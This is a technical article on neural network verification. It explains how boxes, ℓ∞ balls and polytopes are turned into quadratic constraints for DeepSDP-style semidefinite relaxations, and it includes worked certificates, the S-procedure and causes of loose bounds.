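# Describing input sets and output sets by quadratic constraints in neural network verification

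## What has to be encoded, and where does it enter the verification problem?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because a set such as "all images that differ from this photograph by at most ε in each pixel" has infinitely many members. The subject grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can change the label an image classifier assigns. It also covers networks that act as controllers, which might issue a command outside the permitted range.

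Exact methods based on integer programming or satisfiability solvers can settle such questions for networks with piecewise linear parts, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size. Convex relaxations replace the question with an easier one. They may fail to verify a property that holds, but they never verify one that doesn't. One such relaxation is a semidefinite program (SDP), which minimises a linear or other convex function subject to conditions on the eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. SDPs tend to give tighter bounds than linear programs but take more computation.

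An SDP verifier works only with quadratic inequalities, so the user must first put statements such as "each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1" or "the output never exceeds 5" in quadratic form. There is often more than one way to do this. Much of this work builds on DeepSDP, a framework for feed-forward networks that Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) presented in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*.

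### The claim about the network

A feed-forward network with L hidden layers computes its output f(x) from an input x by alternating affine maps with a simple nonlinear function φ:

x⁰ = x,  xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L−1,  f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

The weight matrices Wᵏ and bias vectors bᵏ are fixed after training. In a ReLU network, φ applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), to each coordinate. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the input to its ReLU is its pre-activation.

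Verification aims to prove that a neural network f produces an acceptable output for every input in an input set X. The reachable set f(X) contains every output that the network produces on X, and the safe set Y_safe contains the acceptable outputs, so the claim to prove is f(X) ⊆ Y_safe. For a classifier with one score per class, X might contain all small perturbations of a correctly classified image. Y_safe is then the set of score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score, which is a polytope defined by one linear inequality for each other class.

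Verifying a network by computing the reachable set f(X) directly is difficult because the set can be non-convex and have many pieces. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can output (x, ReLU(x)). On the interval [−1, 1], its reachable set consists of two line segments that meet at an angle. The set contains the endpoints (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, ½), so it is non-convex. With n neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, each contributing its own flat piece.

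An efficient algorithm for deciding reachability in ReLU networks is unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired an earlier proof of this result and identified the number of ReLU nodes as the parameter responsible for the hardness. The problem stays hard even when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

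Verifiers therefore enclose f(X) in a simpler set and check whether the enclosure lies in Y_safe. If it does, the network is safe. If it doesn't, the network may still be safe, and such false alarms become more common as the enclosure gets looser.

For a single linear claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d, where the fixed vector c gives the facet direction, the best possible bound is d* = max cᵀf(x) over X. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) note in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* that any d ≥ d* gives a half-space containing the whole reachable set. A verifier returns one such d, and d − d* measures how loose its bound is.

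### Quadratic constraints on a set

Write [x; 1] for the vector x with a 1 appended. For a symmetric matrix P of matching size, the expression [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] is a quadratic function of x, and the appended 1 makes room for linear and constant terms. A quadratic constraint (QC) on the set X is an inequality

[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0

that holds for every x in X. On the interval [−1, 1] the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 is a QC, with P = diag(−1, 1).

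Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas collect all matrices P with this property in a set 𝒫_X. This set is a convex cone. If P₁ and P₂ each give a valid inequality on X, then so does θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ for any non-negative θ₁ and θ₂, because a sum of non-negative numbers is non-negative. They leave out positive semidefinite matrices (those with no negative eigenvalue), since the inequality would then hold for every x and give no information about X.

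The solver represents X only by the quadratic inequalities from the cone 𝒫_X, or from whatever convenient part of it the user has written down, so any point that satisfies all of them counts as a possible input. The region they define always contains X, but whether it equals X depends on the shape of X and on the inequalities used. For a box, meaning a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate, one quadratic inequality per coordinate describes the set exactly.

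In practice, the user supplies a short list of valid inequalities, and the solver chooses a weight, called a multiplier, for each. P is their weighted sum. Choosing the weights this way adapts the description of X to the claim being verified, because inequalities that do not help can receive weight zero.

### Quadratic constraints on the ReLU

The same idea works for the neurons. The pair (x, y) satisfies y = ReLU(x) exactly when

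y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y² = xy.

Since y(y − x) = 0, y is either 0 or x, and the two inequalities force it to be the larger of the two. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built their SDP for ReLU networks on this encoding in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), and DeepSDP reuses it. The three conditions describe the graph of the ReLU exactly, so there is no approximation yet.

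Attach multipliers η ≥ 0 and ν ≥ 0 to the inequalities and a multiplier λ to the equation. Since xy − y² equals zero on the graph, λ may have either sign, and

λ(xy − y²) + ν(y − x) + ηy ≥ 0

holds for every input–output pair of the neuron. A symmetric matrix Q acting on [x; y; 1] expresses the left-hand side. For a whole layer, one adds up these expressions neuron by neuron. DeepSDP can also add constraints that link neurons i and j, of the form (yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ), which hold because the slope between any two points on the ReLU graph lies between 0 and 1. Fazlyab and his co-authors saw no benefit from such links within a layer, but a clear one across the layers of deeper networks.

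### The S-procedure

The output claim must still be derived from all these inequalities, which can be done with the S-procedure from control theory. To show that a quadratic function q₀ is non-negative wherever q₁, …, qₘ are all non-negative, the S-procedure is to find multipliers τᵢ ≥ 0 such that q₀ − τ₁q₁ − … − τₘqₘ is non-negative *everywhere*. If such multipliers exist, the implication holds, because q₀ is at least τ₁q₁ + … + τₘqₘ, and every term of this sum is non-negative where every qᵢ ≥ 0. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, a condition that SDP solvers handle efficiently. With a single constraint q₁ that some point satisfies strictly, suitable multipliers exist whenever the implication is true. Neural network verification always involves several constraints, and in that case, as *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in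 Hilbert Spaces* (2021) notes in a short review of the method, multipliers still prove the implication but may not exist even when it is true.

### The DeepSDP condition

Take one hidden layer, with z = φ(W⁰x + b⁰) and f(x) = W¹z + b¹. The input constraint is quadratic in x, the activation constraint in W⁰x + b⁰ and z, and the output claim in f(x). To add them up, DeepSDP rewrites each as a quadratic form in one common vector v = [x; z; 1]. This takes only substitution, because the pre-activation and the output are both affine in v. The result is three matrices whose sum has to be negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue:

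M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

| Term | Value of vᵀMv | What it carries | What the solver may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_in(P) | [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] | the input set | multipliers inside P |
| M_mid(Q) | [W⁰x+b⁰; z; 1]ᵀQ[W⁰x+b⁰; z; 1] | the activations | multipliers inside Q |
| M_out(S) | [x; f(x); 1]ᵀS[x; f(x); 1] | the output claim, in the form "≤ 0" | nothing, or the bound d |

For the half-space claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d, the matrix S has the vector c in the two blocks that pair the output with the constant 1, −2d in the bottom corner, and zeros elsewhere. The third term then equals 2(cᵀf(x) − d). The weights and biases are known constants, and the unknown multipliers appear only linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI).

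A solution to the LMI proves the claim. Let x be any point in X, and let v be the vector of values that occur when the network runs on x. The LMI gives vᵀM_in v + vᵀM_mid v + vᵀM_out v ≤ 0. The input term is non-negative because x lies in X and P belongs to 𝒫_X. The activation term is non-negative because z is the actual output of the ReLUs. The output term must therefore be zero or negative, which is the claim. The argument uses only the fact that x lies in X, so it covers all of X. The multipliers that satisfy the LMI form a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the solver that found them.

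If the LMI has no solution, the claim may be false, or it may be true but impossible to prove with the chosen inequalities.

The same method applies to deeper networks, with v stacking the input and all hidden layers and M_mid collecting the constraints of every neuron. A safe set with several linear faces needs one LMI per face, each with its own multipliers. If d is not fixed in advance, the solver can treat it as an unknown and minimise it, which gives the smallest bound that these inequalities can certify instead of a yes-or-no answer. A different choice of S gives an ellipsoid that encloses the outputs.

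Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the condition with its signs reversed. They write set constraints as "≤ 0", put the constant 1 first and require a positive semidefinite sum. They also point out that DeepSDP is the dual of a standard SDP relaxation of the problem "maximise the output subject to quadratic constraints". Raghunathan and his co-authors had worked with the primal relaxation, where the unknowns stand for products of network values and the multipliers do not appear explicitly.

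### One neuron by hand

Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and let the claim be y ≤ 1. Nobody needs an SDP for this, but every part of the method is visible in it. The available constraints are 1 − x² ≥ 0 for the input and xy − y² = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x for the neuron. A certificate is the identity

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

Expanding the right-hand side confirms it. The coefficients of x² (−½ + ½), xy (1 − 1) and y² (−1 + ½ + ½) each sum to zero, leaving ½ + ½ − y = 1 − y.

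The multipliers are the coefficients in front of the constraints: ½ on the input constraint, 1 on the ReLU equation, and 0 on both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which this proof does not use. For x in [−1, 1] and y = ReLU(x), the first term on the right-hand side is non-negative, the second is zero, and the last two are squares, so 1 − y ≥ 0.

To see the same proof as an LMI, double the identity, since S carries 2(y − 1), and read off the matrices in the order x, y, 1 (semicolons separate rows):

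M_in = [−1 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1]

M_mid = [0 1 0; 1 −2 0; 0 0 0]

M_out = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 −2]

Sum = [−1 1 0; 1 −2 1; 0 1 −1]

The sum has eigenvalues 0, −1 and −3, so it is negative semidefinite. Its quadratic form is −(x − y)² − (1 − y)². The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to x = 1 and y = 1, the only point where the neuron attains the bound. No valid certificate can have d below 1, because the network outputs 1 at that point.

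### Where the bound gets loose

The certified d exceeds d* because the inequalities describe the input set poorly, the activations poorly, or both. These causes are easy to confuse, but changing one description while holding the other fixed separates them.

If the input set is the square [−1, 1]² and the network outputs ReLU(x₁), the maximum output is 1. Suppose the user describes the square by the single inequality x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, which defines the disc through its corners. The disc also contains the point (√2, 0), where the network outputs √2. The upper bound therefore cannot fall below √2, even if the ReLU is described exactly. Using one inequality per coordinate, x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1, describes the square exactly and removes this error.

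On the activation side, return to the single neuron and widen its input interval to [−5, 1]. The true maximum of y is still 1. One quadratic inequality, (x + 5)(1 − x) ≥ 0, describes the interval exactly, and the three ReLU conditions describe the neuron exactly. Yet the best bound these constraints yield is 9/8, with the certificate

9/8 − y = ⅛(x + 5)(1 − x) + ½(xy − y²) + ⅛(x − 2y + 2)².

No other multipliers do better, because the S-procedure cannot rule out collections of points that satisfy the constraints only on average. A certificate that holds at every point also holds on average over any collection of points. In one collection of pairs (x, y), x averages ¼, x² averages 4, y averages 9/8, and xy and y² both average 9/4. These averages satisfy all the constraints, even though the individual pairs are not input–output pairs of the neuron. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the same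 effect using a matrix of products. The exact problem requires this matrix to have rank one, which corresponds to a single point, and the relaxation drops that requirement.

One extra inequality about the neuron repairs the bound. On [−5, 1] the ReLU graph lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so y ≤ (x + 5)/6. With that inequality added and the description of the interval unchanged,

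1 − y = [(x + 5)/6 − y] + (1/36)(x + 5)(1 − x) + (1/36)(1 − x)²,

and the bound is 1 again. Linear programming relaxations use this line as a matter of course, which is why Raghunathan and colleagues found them tighter than their SDP for one ReLU in isolation. With several neurons the order can reverse, because the SDP also constrains how the neurons vary together.

The line depends on knowing that x lies in [−5, 1]. Such bounds on the pre-activations can be computed from bounds on the inputs, for example by interval arithmetic, and they tighten the description of each neuron. If they show that a neuron is always active on X, the constraint y ≥ x becomes the equation y = x and its multiplier may take either sign, which DeepSDP exploits. For deeper networks, the method can fail without such bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues certified an error of at most 18% for a four-layer digit classifier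 under perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. When they removed the constraints that bound the intermediate activations, the certified error rose above 90%, making the certificate useless.

Bounds can be loose even when the quadratic constraints describe the input set exactly. Fazlyab and colleagues compared bounds on 100 random networks per depth, with ten inputs ranging over a box. For one hidden layer, the true maximum averaged 1.07 and the DeepSDP bound 1.12; for two layers, the averages were 2.04 and 2.52. A linear programming relaxation gave 1.81 for one layer and 7.62 for two. Because the inequalities admit no points outside the box, the DeepSDP gap comes from the activations and from the way the S-procedure combines the constraints. The gap grew from about 5% with one layer to about 24% with two. For three or more layers, there was no exact maximum to compare with.

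Better descriptions of the activations exist, but they require more computation. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) characterises every purely quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies, but the characterisation involves conditions on 2ⁿ matrices, so numerical work may have to use subsets of these constraints. For smooth activations such as tanh, Khalife and colleagues fit quadratic inequalities to only the part of the curve that the input set can reach, then verify each inequality. For ReLU, where the scalar description is already exact, they tighten the bounds on each neuron and couple neurons in blocks.

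## How does a box become quadratic inequalities?

In n dimensions, the bounds lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ of a box amount to 2n linear inequalities. The quadratic encoding replaces the two bounds on each coordinate with one product:

(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.

When xᵢ lies between its bounds, both factors of (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) are non-negative, so the product is too. When xᵢ is below lᵢ, only the first factor is negative, and when xᵢ is above uᵢ, only the second is, so the product is negative in both cases. The box is therefore exactly the set of points where all n products are non-negative.

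### The matrix

Multiplying out gives −xᵢ² + (lᵢ + uᵢ)xᵢ − lᵢuᵢ ≥ 0. With the multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0 on the diagonal of a matrix Γ, Fazlyab and colleagues write twice the weighted sum of these inequalities as [x;1]ᵀP[x;1], where

P = [−2Γ  Γ(l + u); (l + u)ᵀΓ  −2lᵀΓu].

The factor 2 only avoids fractions. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (2021), which uses the same encoding to build smaller networks, halves each entry. Both versions give the same bounds because the solver can scale the multipliers.

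For example, let x₁ range over [0, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3], with both multipliers equal to 1. Then

P = [−2 0 2; 0 −2 2; 2 2 6],

and at the centre (1, 1) the quadratic form equals 10. This agrees with the products, which are 1 · 1 = 1 and 2 · 2 = 4 there, and twice their sum is 10.

Letting Γ vary over all non-negative diagonal matrices produces infinitely many inequalities, but together they are equivalent to the n product inequalities. Setting γᵢ = 1 and the other multipliers to zero recovers the i-th product inequality, so only points in the box satisfy every inequality. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) calls the constraints in such a finite list "atomic" and uses them to compare DeepSDP with other SDP verifiers.

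### Why multiply the bounds together?

The linear inequalities xᵢ − lᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0 are already quadratic constraints, with a zero quadratic part, so a user could hand them to the solver as they are. The trouble is that they have no curvature. Suppose the claim is x² ≤ 1 on [−1, 1]. With the linear bounds, the S-procedure needs multipliers τ₁, τ₂ ≥ 0 that make

1 − x² − τ₁(1 − x) − τ₂(1 + x)

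non-negative for every real x. No multipliers can do this, because −x² dominates when x is large. With the product (x + 1)(1 − x) = 1 − x², a multiplier of 1 proves the claim at once.

Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye describe an even simpler failure in their handbook chapter, *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*. The minimum of −x² subject to x = 0 is 0, but no multiplier on the equation x = 0 gives a finite lower bound. They therefore square linear equations before relaxing a problem. For inequalities, Fujie and Kojima (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxation for Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*, multiply each linear inequality by one that bounds the same linear function from the other side. For a box, this gives exactly the products above. They prove that if a vertex of the polyhedron defined by the linear inequalities violates one of the problem's other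 constraints, the resulting relaxation excludes that vertex.

Nothing is lost by dropping the linear bounds, because the solver can recover them from the product and a square:

(uᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) = (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) + (uᵢ − xᵢ)².

For a single coordinate, more is true. Any quadratic function q(x) that is non-negative on [l, u] equals a square plus γ(x − l)(u − x) for some γ ≥ 0, so every true quadratic claim about x alone has a certificate. *The extremal volume ellipsoids of convex bodies* (2007) gives a short proof. Take the linear function that equals −√q(l) at l and √q(u) at u. Its square agrees with q at both ends, so the difference between q and this square vanishes at l and u and must be a multiple γ of the product. The linear function also crosses zero somewhere in the interval. At that point the square contributes nothing and q is non-negative, which forces γ ≥ 0. (If the crossing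 is at an endpoint, the same argument works with points close to it.)

This guarantee is consistent with the loose bound of 9/8 for the neuron on [−5, 1], because that claim involved the neuron's output as well as x. The guarantee does not extend to several coordinates, where a box also satisfies products of bounds on different coordinates.

### The ball around a data point

Robustness questions usually allow each coordinate of a data point x\* to change by at most ε. The resulting set is called an ℓ∞ ball, after the norm that measures a vector by its largest absolute entry. Despite its name it is a box, with l = x\* − ε and u = x\* + ε in every coordinate. The products simplify to

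ε² − (xᵢ − x\*ᵢ)² ≥ 0,

and the matrix becomes

P = 2 [−Γ  Γx\*; x\*ᵀΓ  Σγᵢ(ε² − x\*ᵢ²)].

Pixel values often have a permitted range too, such as 0 to 1. The user then takes lᵢ = max(0, x\*ᵢ − ε) and uᵢ = min(1, x\*ᵢ + ε), and the set is still a box. If a pixel may not change, then lᵢ = uᵢ and its product is −(xᵢ − lᵢ)², which is non-negative only at xᵢ = lᵢ. The product requires both bounds to be finite, so a coordinate with a lower bound but no upper bound has only the linear inequality.

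Fazlyab and colleagues reuse the encoding inside the network. The output y of a tanh neuron lies between −1 and 1, so it satisfies 1 − y² ≥ 0. A layer of tanh neurons therefore satisfies a box constraint with its own diagonal matrix of multipliers.

### The ellipsoid behind a certificate

The n products describe the box exactly, but a certificate uses only their weighted sum. Shifting and rescaling the coordinates turns any box with positive widths into [−1, 1]ⁿ, where the products are 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0. If the multipliers add up to 1, their weighted sum is

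γ₁x₁² + … + γₙxₙ² ≤ 1.

When every γᵢ is positive, this inequality describes an ellipsoid centred at the origin, with semi-axes of length 1/√γᵢ along the coordinate directions. The ellipsoid contains the box, and its surface passes through all 2ⁿ vertices because xᵢ² = 1 for every i at a vertex. If some multipliers are zero, the set is unbounded in the corresponding directions. For example, if only γ₁ is nonzero, the set is the slab −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. Requiring the multipliers to add up to 1 is only a convention for describing the shape, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the set unchanged.

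A DeepSDP proof uses the input set only through the inequality [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0, so a certificate for the box also proves its claim for the points of the ellipsoid outside the box, provided the activation constraints hold there. The three basic ReLU conditions hold for every input. A constraint that relies on bounds computed from the box, such as y = x for a neuron that is active throughout the box, may fail outside it. The proof then covers only the points of the ellipsoid where that constraint holds.

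If a claim is true on the box but false somewhere in each of these ellipsoids, no certificate built from the basic ReLU conditions can prove it. For the input set, the solver has to find an ellipsoid on which the claim remains true. It cannot shrink the ellipsoid in all directions at once, because the semi-axes a₁, …, aₙ satisfy 1/a₁² + … + 1/aₙ² = 1. Shortening one semi-axis means lengthening another, and a semi-axis can reach the minimum length of 1 only if all the others become infinite.

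### Different questions, different ellipsoids

Take the simplest question about the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, which is how large x₁ can be. Equal multipliers γᵢ = 1/n give a ball of radius √n. As with the disc around the square, which is the case n = 2, the point (√n, 0, …, 0) keeps the bound from falling below √n, although the true maximum is 1. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate gives the slab instead, and the bound becomes exact:

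1 − x₁ = ½(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₁)².

The slab says nothing about the other coordinates, but the question does not involve them.

For images, the factor √n is large enough to matter. A 28 × 28-pixel image has 784 coordinates, so √n = 28. If each pixel may change by 0.1, the ball through the corners of the box has radius 2.8. It therefore includes images in which one pixel has changed by 2.8, even though pixel values span a range of only 1.

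If the question is how large the sum x₁ + … + xₙ can be, the slab is useless, because x₂ can grow without limit inside it. Here the ball is the right choice:

n − (x₁ + … + xₙ) = ½ Σ(1 − xᵢ²) + ½ Σ(1 − xᵢ)².

The bound is n, which the box attains at the vertex (1, …, 1). The ball extends well beyond the box along the coordinate axes, but no farther than the box in the direction of this vertex.

For a general linear function cᵀx, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a maximum over the ellipsoid of √(c₁²/γ₁ + … + cₙ²/γₙ). The best multipliers are proportional to |cᵢ|, and they bring the bound down to |c₁| + … + |cₙ|, the true maximum over the box. The values for two coordinates show how much the best shape depends on the question:

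| Function to bound | Maximum over the box | Bound with γ = (1, 0), slab | Bound with γ = (½, ½), disc | Bound with γ = (¾, ¼), ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | none | 2 | 2.31 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 4 | none | 4.47 | 4 |

A theorem of Fujie and Kojima explains why the relaxation gives exact bounds on linear functions of the input. If the relaxation has a strictly feasible point, its bound is the same as the one from imposing every convex quadratic inequality that is a non-negative combination of the original constraints. For a box alone, these inequalities describe the ellipsoids and slabs that enclose it, and their intersection is the box. The equations that describe the neurons are not convex, so this argument no longer guarantees an exact bound when the constraints include a network.

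Nesterov and his co-authors report a related result for maximising a quadratic function over the vertices of [−1, 1]ⁿ. One can relax the problem by maximising over the whole sphere of radius √n, or over the whole box, and for a fixed objective the two bounds can differ. But the term Σuᵢ(xᵢ² − 1) is zero at every vertex, so adding it to the objective leaves the original problem unchanged for any coefficients uᵢ. They show that optimising these coefficients makes the sphere bound equal to the SDP bound. If the objective is also required to stay concave, so that the problem is tractable, the box bound equals the SDP bound too, and the sphere bound is then as tight as the box bound.

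### One certificate or several

Each face of a safe set has its own LMI and multipliers, so each can also have its own ellipsoid around the input box. When Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the outputs of a small network in a six-sided polygon, they can use six different ellipsoids. For a network that copies its input, the solver can show that both outputs are at most 1 on [−1, 1]² by using the slab −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 for the first output and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 for the second, and both bounds are exact.

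Combining the two questions into one makes the bound worse. The network

f(x) = x₂ + z, with z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

returns the larger of its two inputs, so f(x) ≤ 1 says the same as the two separate claims together. Yet one certificate has to cover the single output, and the best bound it can prove is √2. To see why, consider the inputs (√2, 0) and (0, √2). Both lie outside the square, and the network returns √2 for each. Over the pair, x₁² averages 1 and so does x₂², which means that γ₁(1 − x₁²) + γ₂(1 − x₂²) averages zero whatever the multipliers are. For at least one of the two inputs this sum is then non-negative, and a certificate has to cover that input as well. Knowing that the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2] on the square doesn't help, because it equals √2 or −√2 at these two points.

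The disc attains this value, with the certificate

√2 − f(x) = (1/√2) [ (1 − ½x₁² − ½x₂²) + ((x₁ − x₂)z − z²) + (½(x₁ + x₂) − 1/√2)² + (z − ½(x₁ − x₂) − 1/√2)² ].

The first bracket is the input constraint with equal weights, the second is zero by the ReLU equation, and the rest are squares. The slab that gives an exact bound for x₁ leaves x₂ unbounded, and the other slab gives an exact bound for x₂ but leaves x₁ unbounded. Equal weights are the best compromise, though they loosen the bound by 41%.

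An ellipsoid around all the outputs is described by a single quadratic inequality. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore compute it from one LMI with one matrix P, so the same input ellipsoid must be used for every output direction. For the network that copies its input on [−1, 1]², the output ellipse must contain the input ellipse, whose area is π/√(γ₁γ₂). Equal weights minimize this area, giving a disc of area 2π (about 6.28) around a square of area 4. The separate half-space bounds give the square itself.

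The same weighting appears outside neural networks, where it is used to find a small ellipsoid containing the intersection of several given ones. *On Equivalence and Computational Efficiency of the Major Relaxation Methods* (2018) assigns one multiplier to each given ellipsoid and optimises the multipliers together with the enclosing ellipsoid. It proves that this S-procedure method finds the same ellipsoid as the SDP relaxation, but describes the result as suboptimal because a smaller enclosing ellipsoid may exist.

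## How are polytopes and zonotopes encoded?

A box bounds each coordinate separately, while a polytope can also bound combinations of coordinates, such as the sum of two inputs or the difference between two sensor readings. A polytope is the solution set of m linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h, where row i of the matrix H gives the inequality Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ. As with the two bounds of a box, multiplying these inequalities in pairs produces quadratic constraints.

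Let sᵢ = hᵢ − Hᵢx be the slack of row i. It is positive where x satisfies the row with room to spare, zero on the boundary and negative where x violates the row. Every slack is non-negative on the polytope, and so is the product of any two. Fazlyab and colleagues give each product sᵢsⱼ a multiplier Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add the results:

(Hx − h)ᵀΓ(Hx − h) ≥ 0.

The matrix Γ is symmetric, with non-negative entries and zeros on the diagonal, so there are m(m−1)/2 multipliers to choose. Multiplying out gives

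P = [HᵀΓH  −HᵀΓh; −hᵀΓH  hᵀΓh].

The diagonal of Γ is zero because multiplying a row by itself gives only sᵢ² ≥ 0, which is true everywhere. A positive entry Γᵢᵢ adds a positive semidefinite matrix to the sum that must be negative semidefinite in the LMI, so setting Γᵢᵢ to zero never invalidates a certificate.

Take the triangle x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Its slacks are x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂, and its three products are

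x₁x₂ ≥ 0,  x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0,  x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0.

With all multipliers equal to 1, the sum of the products gives the constraint x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which describes an ellipse through the three vertices. Other multipliers give different regions. For example, the first product alone allows all points whose coordinates are both positive or both negative.

### When the products describe the polytope exactly

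The product of two slacks is positive when both are negative, so a point that violates every row satisfies all the product constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore call the description exact when no such point exists, that is, when the set {Hx > h} is empty. They argue that a point outside the polytope then violates some row and satisfies another, so the constraint on the product of these two rows excludes it.

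The argument has a small gap when the satisfied row holds with equality. Its slack is then zero, which makes the product zero, so nothing excludes the point. This happens with the inequalities x₁ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0. No point violates all three, since x₁ cannot be both positive and negative. The product constraints reduce to x₁ = 0 and leave x₂ free, so the point (0, 1) satisfies them all although it violates x₂ ≤ 0.

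Bounded polytopes with an interior do not have this problem. For them there are positive weights ρ₁, …, ρₘ with Hᵀρ = 0 and hᵀρ > 0, which means that the weighted slacks add up to the same positive number r = hᵀρ at every point x, inside the polytope or outside:

ρ₁s₁ + … + ρₘsₘ = r.

To find the weights, for each row i let rᵢ be the largest value of sᵢ on the polytope. It is finite because the polytope is bounded, and positive because the polytope has an interior. Since sᵢ ≤ rᵢ on the polytope, linear programming duality gives μⱼ ≥ 0 with rᵢ − sᵢ = μ₁s₁ + … + μₘsₘ for every x. Moving sᵢ to the right-hand side expresses the constant rᵢ as a non-negative combination of slacks in which sᵢ has a coefficient of at least 1. Adding these equations over all m rows gives the identity, with every ρⱼ at least 1.

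Exactness follows in two lines. At a point outside the polytope, at least one term ρᵢsᵢ is negative. The terms add up to r > 0, so another term ρⱼsⱼ must be strictly positive, and the product sᵢsⱼ is strictly negative. (For a bounded polytope with no interior, r could be zero, but a sum of zero with one negative term still needs a positive one.)

Products of pairs of inequalities may not be enough to describe an unbounded set. A single half-space has only one inequality, so there is no pair to multiply. The products can also fail for a cone. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends DeepSDP to random inputs with a known mean and covariance, and uses the zero-diagonal form for a classifier's scores. The score f₀ of the right class should be the highest, but the products (f₀ − fᵢ)(f₀ − fⱼ) are also non-negative when f₀ is the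 lowest score. The linear inequalities f₀ − fᵢ ≥ 0 distinguish these two cases.

### What happens to the linear inequalities

For a box, the solver can recover the linear bounds from the products and a square. The same holds for every bounded polytope with interior, as multiplying the identity for the slacks by sᵢ shows:

r sᵢ = ρᵢsᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼ sᵢsⱼ.

In the triangle, for instance, the slacks add up to 1, and x₁ = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂).

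Suppose a certificate uses sᵢ ≥ 0 with multiplier τ. We can replace this inequality with the products sᵢsⱼ, with multipliers τρⱼ/r, and leave out the square sᵢ². This subtracts a positive semidefinite matrix from the left-hand side of the LMI, so that side stays negative semidefinite. Therefore, adding the linear inequalities to the products never improves the bound for a bounded polytope with nonempty interior.

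*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* lists the linear input inequalities among the constraints that DeepSDP omits, but by the identity, omitting them does not weaken the relaxation. The paper's experiments are consistent with this, though they test a different and usually tighter relaxation. In that relaxation, each row has its own slack variable and every entry of the matrix of products must be non-negative, so the constraints from pairwise products of the rows hold automatically. On 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, removing the linear input constraints affected the bounds less than any other removal, and some bounds remained exact. Removing the non-negativity of the products, which covers neurons as well as inputs, made the bounds useless, with relative errors of 243 or more.

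Squaring the identity instead of multiplying it by one slack gives another useful fact:

r² = Σᵢ ρᵢ²sᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ρᵢρⱼ sᵢsⱼ.

With the multipliers Γᵢⱼ = ρᵢρⱼ, the constraint becomes ρ₁²s₁² + … + ρₘ²sₘ² ≤ r², which describes an ellipsoid around the polytope. If a polytope is bounded and has a nonempty interior, the products of its inequalities can therefore always provide the curvature that a certificate needs, as long as the user keeps enough of them.

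### Dropping pairs

The number of products grows with the square of the number of rows. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest a heuristic for reducing it, which is to keep the pair (i, j) only if the hyperplanes Hᵢx = hᵢ and Hⱼx = hⱼ meet on the polytope X. They regard the product as not tight if the hyperplanes meet only outside X. Checking each pair means solving one linear feasibility problem to find an x with sᵢ = sⱼ = 0 and all other slacks non-negative.

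Suppose the sides of a regular hexagon lie at distance 1 from its centre, and each Hᵢ is the unit vector perpendicular to side i. The six sides form 15 pairs of three kinds.

| Angle between Hᵢ and Hⱼ | Pairs | Where the two lines meet | HᵢHⱼᵀ | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (adjacent sides) | 6 | at a vertex | ½ | keep |
| 120° (one side between them) | 6 | outside, at distance 2 from the centre | −½ | drop |
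| 180° (opposite sides) | 3 | nowhere, the lines are parallel | −1 | drop |

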